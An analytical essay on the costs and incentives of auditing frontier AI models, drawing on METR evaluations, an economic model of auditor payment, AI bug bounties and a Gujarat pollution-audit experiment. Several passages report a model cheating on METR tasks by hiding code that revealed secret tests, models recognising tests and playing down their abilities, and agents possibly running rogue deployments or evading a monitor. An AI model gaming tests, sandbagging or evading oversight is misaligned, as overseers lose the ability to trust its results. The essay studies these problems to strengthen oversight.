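METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one full evaluation. METR staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and people flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers check those runs before METR calculates a result.

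If each run cost $10, as AISI's did on average, computing would cost about $10,000. METR's bill may be quite different, but the comparison suggests that computing isn't the main expense of a test at this scale. METR's tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows spending of $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries. METR's accounts understate the computing it uses because developers give it free credits.

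Test tasks also require human work. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. To measure how long tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of them, and uses the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times.

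Testing becomes expensive as models improve. Suppose an evaluator wants 30 new tasks that each take a person a 40-hour week, and pays three people $100 an hour to attempt each one. The human attempts would cost $360,000. AISI's data suggest that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At roughly $60 for 50 million tokens, near the top of what AISI paid, a one-billion-token run would cost $1,200, and six runs on each of the 30 tasks would cost $216,000. The evaluator would have to pay for tokens again with every model it tests, but not for the human attempts.

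More human attempts would make the comparison less noisy but not necessarily accurate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR used a small, biased sample of its peers and unrealistic tasks. Recruiting 10 times as many people from the same circles would fix the sample's size but not its bias. METR itself expects its human times to be longer than professionals would need in their own jobs, because the people it hires start without knowing the background to the work.

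### Errors that more runs leave alone

Repetition reduces random error. If the test itself is wrong, more runs only give a more precise wrong answer.

A set of tasks can be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where its ability ended. Running the same tasks again would do little to reduce the uncertainty at the upper end of that range. METR needed harder tasks, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set.

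A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on AI risk, that a model that thinks at length before it answers could decide to play down its abilities, and that the evaluator wouldn't see why if the reasoning were hidden. If the model recognises every test and behaves well, p is zero in the test whatever it is in real use, and no number of runs will reveal the fault. If it recognises nine tests in 10, p in the test falls to a tenth of its value in real use. An auditor who needed 50 runs to find AISI's 8.2% behaviour would then need about 520 for the same chance of finding it.

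Judgement calls can matter more than either problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score those runs.

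| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which measures how well a model solves tasks by permitted means. This could underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Counting the same run as a success credits the model with work that might take a person weeks, when it only exploited a flaw in the test. Excluding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

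METR considered none of the three figures robust. More runs might narrow the range of 5 to 40 hours, but they wouldn't resolve which row of the table to use. Better tasks with fewer loopholes would help, so spending on engineers rather than tokens would probably have done more in this case. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the evidence came from the developer.

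Because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, METR thought that any worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. But METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR considers it impossible to distinguish real improvement from hidden misbehavior through traditional testing before release, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

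### What access permits an auditor to conclude

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR needed the raw reasoning to see how the model reasoned about the test. An auditor with more money but access only to the public product would have been in a worse position, however many runs it paid for.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which in effect limit what an auditor may conclude from a given degree of access. At level 1, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more unpublished information and can assess risk across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4, which aren't yet feasible, would rely even less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for all developers of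 advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

More money alone can't move an auditor up this scale. A level 1 auditor with 10 times the budget can describe more precisely how a model behaves in tests, but still can't tell whether the company trained the model the way it claims. The auditor would need records of training and computing use, or interviews with staff, and the company decides whether to provide them.

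METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows what wider access can add. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information on how the companies used them. They concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says it could state this limit without the caveats that earlier projects needed because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. METR was describing its own work to its donors, but the conclusion does concern how companies monitor and use AI, and tests of a public model would reveal little about that.

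This kind of testing can be cheap. In the autumn of 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Getting OpenAI's permission was much harder than funding the work. Even at $503,000 a year, the highest salary in METR's job postings, their combined six weeks would cost about $58,000.

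Funding can make developers more willing to give auditors access. A developer that shares secrets with an auditor has to trust the auditor's security, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or use AI to summarise records that the company can't share directly. They also want donors, governments and developers to fund research that would make levels 3 and 4 feasible. That research would help auditors detect more in later years, but not in the next audit.

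Deeper access can come with limits on what the auditor may report. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on unpublished information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But such an agreement can raise d while giving the developer a way to lower r.

### Time and skilled staff

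More computing power can speed up a test only so far. METR thinks its 1,000 or so runs should in theory take about a day, because many can happen at once. In practice, equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs, so the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that allows four working days, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, rules out an evaluation like METR's at any budget. More reviewers would shorten the work somewhat, but they can't read a run until it finishes, and the steps of a long task have to happen in order.

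METR's recent fundraising is a rough test of whether an auditor with more money can hire those reviewers. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with revenue of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors may pay out the commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but $71 million is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024.

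METR's staff seems to have grown much more slowly. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person organisation in April 2026, and Business Standard, citing a Business Insider interview, later put it at around 35. In that interview, Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money. $71 million would pay 35 people for four years at the top advertised salary of $503,000.

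Barnes spoke before METR announced the $71 million, although it had already raised substantial sums, and as a chief executive who was recruiting, she had reason to advertise her vacancies. Money does help auditors hire staff, though slowly. METR was more positive in its progress report for March to June, where it credited donors' generosity and strong interest from candidates with helping it hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, and move several contractors into full-time jobs.

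In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. It cites limited capacity as a reason for such gaps. Higher salaries might help METR close them by attracting staff from other evaluators. That would improve METR's audits but weaken those of the other evaluators, unless the pay also persuaded people to enter the field or leave jobs at AI developers.

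### Where the curve flattens

One can put these limits into the detection formula. Let A be the share of serious faults that can appear at all, given the auditor's access and tasks. Then

d = A × (1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ)

Suppose an auditor's tests can reveal 60% of the serious faults in an AI system, each of those faults shows up and gets noticed in 1% of runs, and a run costs $10. An auditor that spends $1,000 on 100 runs would find 38% of the serious faults. With $5,000 it would find almost 60%, and with $50,000 it would still find 60%, because the remaining faults lie in places it can't see. If the developer then opened its internal records and the share that tests can reveal rose to 80%, an auditor with $5,000 would find 79%.

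A shortage of staff can flatten the curve earlier. If the auditor has only enough people to review 100 runs, its chance of finding the fault stays at 38% however many more runs it pays for. Rarer faults also take more runs to find. If a fault appears and gets noticed in one run in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs, costing $300,000, to reach 95% of the ceiling. How much extra money helps at a given budget therefore depends on how rare the faults are, as well as on the auditor's access and staff.

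An evaluator that has to stop its runs at 2.5 million tokens would probably gain a lot from more funding, at least for tasks where a model can check its own work. METR, which has free computing credits and more money than it can quickly spend on hiring, would probably gain less. Both situations can change, because each new generation of models can use more tokens and solve more of the existing tasks, and evaluators then have to pay for longer runs and harder tests.

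## Flat fees, bounties and fees that can be taken back

More funding improves the work of an evaluator that spends its whole budget on testing, at least up to a point. But a government funding auditors often can't tell which of them will spend the money that way. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models this problem and compares a flat fee, a bounty and a fee that can be taken back. In the model, AI companies also react to how good their auditors are, which changes what each kind of payment achieves.

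### How the model works

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that requires every company to use an auditor. Each auditor first chooses whether to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor invests in tools and talent and, in the main simulations, has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality auditor never catches one. Without government money, the investment leaves a high-quality auditor with a profit of −1 in arbitrary units, compared with 0 for a low-quality one. The government can't tell which auditors are high-quality.

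Companies can see whether the auditor has chosen to be high-quality before they decide how to behave. They have three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the auditor is high-quality.

In the model, companies compete in pairs to be first to a valuable market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster by a factor s, but it risks a disaster in which the company loses the prize. An auditor that catches an unsafe company forces it to slow down. In the main simulations, the caught company moves at half the speed of a safe one.

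In one of Bova et al.'s examples, the speed factor is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With low-quality auditors, two safe companies would earn 49 each and two unsafe ones only 30. But a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and earns −1, so neither wants to be safe alone. With high-quality auditors, a company with an unsafe rival earns 39 by being safe and no more than about 25 by being unsafe, so high-quality auditing makes companies behave safely.

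Bova et al. use "dilemma zone" for the range of risks where society would prefer safety but companies left to themselves would skip it. Given the payoffs and a speed factor of 1.5, the zone runs from a disaster risk of about 33% to about 78%.

Auditors and companies in the model tend to copy peers who earn more, and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating the best strategy. Bova et al. work out what share of the time the market spends in each combination of strategies in the long run.

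### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose the government sets aside an amount g for each company an auditor checks. With a flat fee, the auditor always keeps g. With a bounty, it gets g only when it catches an unsafe company. With a forfeitable fee, it gets g in advance and loses it if it misses an unsafe company. Bova et al. call bounties "Adversarial Incentives" and forfeitable fees "Vigilant Incentives". At g = 1.2, the value in the main simulations, auditors earn the following profits.

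| Payment | Companies' strategy | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Any | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | Always safe | −1 | 0 |
| Bounty | Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 |
| Bounty | Safe only with a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 |
| Forfeitable fee | Always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Forfeitable fee | Always unsafe | −0.57 | 0 |
| Forfeitable fee | Safe only with a high-quality auditor | 0.2 | 0 |

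High-quality auditors earn more than low-quality ones only in the last row. A flat fee raises the profits of both by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which quality an auditor chooses.

The bounty fails because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so an auditor who has paid for better tools catches nothing and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty might attract good auditors while companies were still unsafe, but the auditors would lose that income once companies adapted. Bova et al. conclude that spending more on bounties can't reduce the risk.

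A forfeitable fee pays a good auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour even if it never catches anyone. When companies adapt to their auditor, a high-quality auditor earns r_h + g, where r_h is its profit without government money. A low-quality auditor earns r_l + g × p_l², where p_l is its chance of catching an unsafe company. (The square presumably means that it must catch both companies in a race to keep the fee.) High quality therefore pays when

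g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With r_l = 0, r_h = −1 and p_l = 0, the fee must exceed 1, the extra cost of good auditing. In the simulations, a fee of 1.2 leads many auditors in the dilemma zone to invest in good auditing, and companies become safer. But companies sometimes drift into being safe whoever audits them, and a low-quality auditor can then keep the fee without doing useful work. Some auditors then stop investing, and once enough have stopped, unsafe behaviour returns.

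Bova et al. also tried splitting the budget between bounties and forfeitable fees. Paying 10% as bounties did little harm, but paying 20% made the system fail. They take this as evidence against mixing the two, but a simpler explanation is that putting 20% of a budget of 1.2 into bounties cuts the forfeitable part to 0.96, below the threshold of 1. Adding a bounty to a full forfeitable fee might do no harm.

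### When the fee is too large

Bova et al. find that a forfeitable fee reduces welfare if it is too large. Some companies will be unsafe whoever audits them. Auditors won't invest in catching these companies for a modest fee, but they will for a much larger one. They then slow down companies whose risks are worth taking in the model, which Bova et al. call overregulation. For the same reason, a detection rate of about 60% works better in their main case than a much higher one.

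This result depends on a narrow measure of welfare. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it, and welfare is the sum of what companies earn. If skipping safety work makes a company s times as fast, the risk is then worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, which is 75% when s is four. Bova et al. use a speed factor of about four and a risk of about 50% to illustrate large language models, and they conclude that audits would mainly bring overregulation in that case.

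Their answer changes when they add harm to the public. If that harm equals, say, 20% of society's benefit from getting new AI early, audits improve welfare far more, and with large enough harms overregulation is no longer an important concern. The warning against overpaying auditors therefore matters little for faults that could hurt many people outside the company.

### If companies can't hide their faults from good auditors

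AI developers often do know how good their auditor is, as the model assumes, because they negotiate the contract and see what access the auditor asks for. But a developer can't remove a fault that it doesn't know about. Let u be the share of companies that still have a serious fault when a high-quality auditor arrives. With a 60% detection rate, a bounty covers the extra cost of good auditing when

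0.6 × u × g > 1

The bounty must exceed about 5.6 if 30% of companies have a fault, and about 17 if 10% do. The auditor collects about 1 per audit on average in both cases, so rarer faults make the auditor's income more erratic but don't raise the government's average bill. No bounty works if u is zero, as it is in the model once companies adapt.

The same condition applies if companies can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Auditors would then start investing once the share of unsafe companies rose above 1/(0.6g). A larger bounty would lower that threshold, so spending more on bounties would reduce the risk after all.

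Bounties can also be much cheaper than forfeitable fees. In the earlier example of an auditor with $5 million of exposure, a forfeitable fee of $6 million raised detection to 29%. A $3 million bounty would do the same, because the auditor collects the bounty for every fault it reports but loses the forfeitable fee for only half the faults it misses. The bounty, plus a flat fee just large enough for the auditor to accept the job, would cost about $0.9 million on average, compared with about $5.4 million for the forfeitable fee.

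### If the government doesn't learn of misses

In the model, the government always discovers when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. If it instead discovers a miss with probability m, a low-quality auditor that catches nothing keeps its fee the rest of the time, and the threshold rises from 1 to 1/m. The government would have to pay more than 2 per audit if it discovered half the misses, and more than 20 if it discovered 5%. The fee of 1.2 works only if the government discovers at least 83% of misses.

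Bova et al. acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that understands the latest AI systems and can monitor companies independently. Their model leaves out the cost of that monitoring. With a bounty, the auditor supplies the evidence and the government only has to check it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes something similar to a forfeitable fee: developers must buy liability insurance, so insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

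The forfeitable fee is less effective when low-quality auditors catch some faults. If they caught 40% of unsafe companies, the threshold would be 1.19, just below the 1.2 paid in the simulations. If they caught 50%, it would be 1.33. The government would be paying more for a smaller improvement in detection.

When Bova et al. reduced the number of companies in their model from 50 to 10, companies' behaviour became more erratic and the forfeitable fee helped less. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model doesn't include competition or collusion between auditors. Since few companies build the most capable AI systems, the smaller benefit found with 10 companies is probably the better guide.

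### Bribes and false accusations

An inspector who would lose a reward by staying silent is harder to bribe. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, worked out how large that reward must be. An offender and an inspector have nothing to gain from a corrupt deal when

reward ≥ fine for the offence − expected fines for bribery

But the reward also tempts the inspector to accuse innocent people, or to demand money for leaving them alone. If a false accusation comes to light with probability k, and the inspector then loses the reward and pays a penalty P, false accusations are profitable when

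reward > kP / (1 − k)

Suppose a bad report would cost a developer $50 million, and a corrupt deal would expose the two sides to $10 million in expected fines. A bounty of at least $40 million would rule out the deal. But if half of false accusations come to light and the penalty for making one is $5 million, any bounty above $5 million makes false accusations profitable, so no bounty prevents both problems. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best reward lies at one of these two limits, which means the government has to choose whether to tolerate corrupt deals or false accusations.

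False accusations also weaken the incentive to obey the law. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, offenders can expect to pay $1,000, but innocent people can expect to lose $200 because inspectors frame them or extort money from them, so obeying the law saves only $800. If auditors often reported safe AI systems as unsafe, developers would likewise gain less from making their systems safe.

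Bova et al. think AI auditors could fake or exaggerate evidence of unsafe behaviour fairly easily, and would be most tempted to when companies are behaving well. For instance, an auditor might build a contrived test that provokes a model into misbehaving. They also worry that bounties would set auditors against AI companies, many of which employ people who want stronger safety measures.

Relying on penalties alone can be counterproductive. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied how to pay an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and might take bribes. They found that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution. One likely reason is that inspectors who hope for bribes have a motive to look for violations, which they lose when bribes become too risky. Mookherjee and Png still recommend eliminating bribery because they find it an inefficient way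 to motivate inspectors.

### Bounties at AI companies

AI developers already pay bounties to outside researchers. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In autumn 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. The highest base payment stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

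Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many topics. It first offered up to $15,000 for breaking unreleased safeguards. It later offered up to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Bounty programmes avoid the failure in Bova et al.'s model because the developer wants researchers to succeed. It sets up the bounty itself and usually isn't punished for what the researchers find. Bova et al. cite evidence that these programmes consistently find vulnerabilities and cost about as much as a few extra software engineers. But Bova et al. would expect the failure to return if a regulator penalised companies based on bounty results.

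A bounty also steers researchers towards whatever it pays for. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty that includes attacks in which hostile text takes control of a user's AI agent. The attack has to work at least half the time. One that worked one time in 10 would earn nothing, although an attacker who tried it 10 times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers paying only for flaws that offer a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who discovered that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test might struggle to propose such a fix.

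Bounties don't pay anyone to document tests that found nothing. A customer reading an audit report needs that record to judge what a clean result means. If nobody claims a bounty, the system may be sound, or researchers may have thought the prize too small to be worth the effort.

The size of a bounty affects how much effort a researcher can justify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that made the model answer five dangerous biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. A researcher with a 10% chance of winning $50,000 could justify spending up to $5,000 on the search, or about two and a half days of work at METR's top advertised salary. Under the original terms, each extra competitor lowered everyone else's chance of being first.

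Researchers in the original programme had to keep all their prompts, results and findings confidential, so OpenAI decides whether to tell the public about a fault. Larger prizes may therefore raise d, the chance that somebody finds a fault, without raising r.

When false claims take almost no effort to make, bounties attract them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026. They said it gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The software platform GitHub responded to the same problem by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

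curl still accepts reports but pays nothing for them, as its lead developer explains in Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. By April, reports were arriving at slightly more than twice the 2025 rate. In his weekly update of 11 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that their quality remained high even though most people had used AI to produce them. Many researchers will evidently report faults without a reward. But AI tools were improving at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the end of the bounty affected quality. Nor did false alarms disappear. Later in the year, Stenberg (2026) put the share of vulnerability reports that described only an ordinary bug at about 43%.

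OpenAI's security programme tries to discourage weak claims by paying more for high-quality reports, and it gives particular weight to a reliable demonstration of the flaw. A researcher can demonstrate an attack that works on demand. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model would misbehave in real use but not in a test, or that a company's management ignores warnings, so bounties are poorly suited to finding those faults.

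## Central payment and re-checks in an Indian experiment and in US audit inspections

A forfeitable fee works only if somebody finds out what the auditor missed. In 2009 and 2010, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had a second team repeat some of its auditors' readings. It also changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how much they earned. Duflo and colleagues ran the reform with the regulator as a randomised experiment, and compared the auditors' reported readings with the second team's.

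### The old rules

Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other plants.

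Plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

### What changed for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

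Plants under the new rules had to use an auditor drawn at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, compared with the roughly 24,000 that other plants reported paying. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings would be repeated. The colleges otherwise audited only a more polluting class of plants, so they didn't compete with the auditors for clients.

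Auditors' fees began to depend on the re-checks in the second year. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues took the difference between the auditor's readings and the college's, divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, and averaged the results into one score per auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. A weakness of this formula is that readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low.

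Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors there didn't know about these visits, and the results didn't affect anyone's pay.

### How accurate the reports became

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the colleges found readings in that range for only 19%. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

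The pattern held across all the pollutants, and the new rules removed most of it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of real breaches that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row follows from the first two if every breach the auditors reported was real. It is a rough estimate of audit quality, Q, with a breach of a pollution limit standing in for a serious fault in an AI system. The comparison can't show whether Q was low under the old rules because d was low or because r was low, since an auditor who never took a reading files the same report as one who took it and hid the result.

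Duflo and colleagues estimated that false compliance fell by about 80%. But roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to account for such differences, the estimated fall shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is about two-thirds of the original rate of false compliance. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

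More accurate reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules, mostly because of a fall in water pollution. The estimate partly reflects extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

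The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. AI developers would likewise have little reason to fix a fault if nobody acted on an accurate report of it.

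### What the experiment says about money

Auditors under the new rules earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old market price. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees (6,000 for travel and 20,000 for sampling and laboratory work). So on average the increase didn't fully cover the extra cost of honest work, although costs varied and for some auditors it more than covered them.

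Because the fee was flat in the first year, an auditor who invented the readings could have kept all of it and been 26,000 rupees better off than one who did the work. Yet auditors reported more pollution at plants under the new rules from the start. They may have feared losing future work if the re-checks exposed them. If so, the higher fee gave them more to lose, as in Becker and Stigler's theory.

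A general increase in income doesn't explain the change, because it should have made firms report more honestly at every plant. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. A direct comparison with the re-checks also suggests that reporting was more honest under the new rules, but it covers far fewer readings and isn't statistically conclusive when limited to differences within the same firm.

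This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the fee from that of the re-checks, because a firm received both at the same plants. The higher fee may have been necessary, since few auditors would keep doing audits that cost them 40,000 rupees for a fee of 24,000. To find out, a regulator would have to give some auditors the higher fee without re-checks, and others the re-checks without the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately.

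They argue that each part would have been weak alone. With a higher fee but no re-checks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. With re-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still gain clients from a reputation for leniency. With random assignment but the old fee, auditors wouldn't have had enough money to take the readings. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

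When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors reported 0.26 standard deviations more pollution at plants under the new rules, while their reports for plants under the old rules stayed flat. The average fee didn't change, so this is evidence that the terms of payment affected reporting at a constant budget. But the timing of the change wasn't random. Auditors also learned their first-year scores, and the regulator received a summary of their accuracy, so some of the increase could have come from the feedback or the fear of losing work.

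The size of the bonus also suggests that something besides money influenced the auditors. An auditor who moved from the least accurate quarter to the most accurate half gained 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the estimated 26,000 it cost to start taking proper readings. The bonus would have been enough for an auditor who already took the readings and only had to stop altering them.

Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when their work at one of those plants had just been re-checked. Their fee had not changed, so they had probably realised that they might face more re-checks. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

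The regulator also tried spending more on its own inspections. It hired recently retired staff to inspect a random half of a larger group of plants, which raised inspections from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a version of the study for one of its funders, gives preliminary results. The extra visits led to more citations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The audit reform may have worked better than the extra inspections, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

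Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant, counting monitoring, auditors' effort and pollution control equipment, and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They say these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Adoption without the re-checks

The regulator's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's approval, which came in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL, a research network that includes Duflo and her colleagues, presents the change as the adoption of the reforms they tested.

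The state left out an important part, the on-site re-checks. 3ie, which helped to fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that these had still not begun in 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead. None of them explained the delay to 3ie, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors could be responsible.

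Random assignment of auditors continued. *Allotment Of Auditor Vice versa Industry under Environment Audit Scheme*, an official letter for 2020–21 from the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), the state's regulator, assigns a university to audit a chemical company under the 2015 order.

Gujarat therefore ended up with random assignment and fixed fees but no re-checks. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate its auditors became under those rules, but there are signs that their reports were unreliable. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, published in 2022, found that the reports' air pollution readings didn't match those from the regulator's inspections and from continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports included a plant's total emissions, and five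 of those totals were calculated incorrectly. All the noise readings CAG checked were taken during the day, although a separate limit applies at night.

The mismatches don't prove that auditors were inventing data, because pollution can differ from one day to the next and CAG's sample included power stations and refineries, which are larger than the plants in the experiment. Random re-checks would have investigated such mismatches, but the regulator had fewer people to carry them out. The state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, although the number of permits the regulator had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

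Officials in the Indian states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's reform but made no changes. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a system of outside auditors to build on. In August 2025, the national government issued Environment Audit Rules that include provisions for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Policy Circle lists auditors' independence and funding among the challenges the rules still face.

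No one appears to have repeated the whole Gujarat experiment. The closest test of random assignment comes from Italy, where a 2011 reform assigned auditors to municipalities at random instead of letting local politicians choose them. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that municipalities then ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was largest where auditors had been most at risk of undue influence by the people they audited. It also grew with the auditor's expertise, so random assignment may work less well if it sends inexperienced auditors to difficult clients. The study measured municipal finances, which are only indirect evidence of audit accuracy.

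### Inspecting auditors in the United States

Auditors of US listed companies have faced outside checks since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those that look risky and a few at random. They read the files and question the audit team, concentrating on the difficult parts. The PCAOB then publishes the deficiencies it found without naming the clients, but it keeps criticisms of the firm's overall quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

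In Gujarat, the colleges took their own readings and could show that an auditor's figure was wrong. A PCAOB inspector judges only the auditor's process and doesn't audit the company again. This is cheaper than a second audit and gives the inspector a better view of how the auditor reached its conclusion, but the inspector can miss a wrong conclusion if the audit was well documented.

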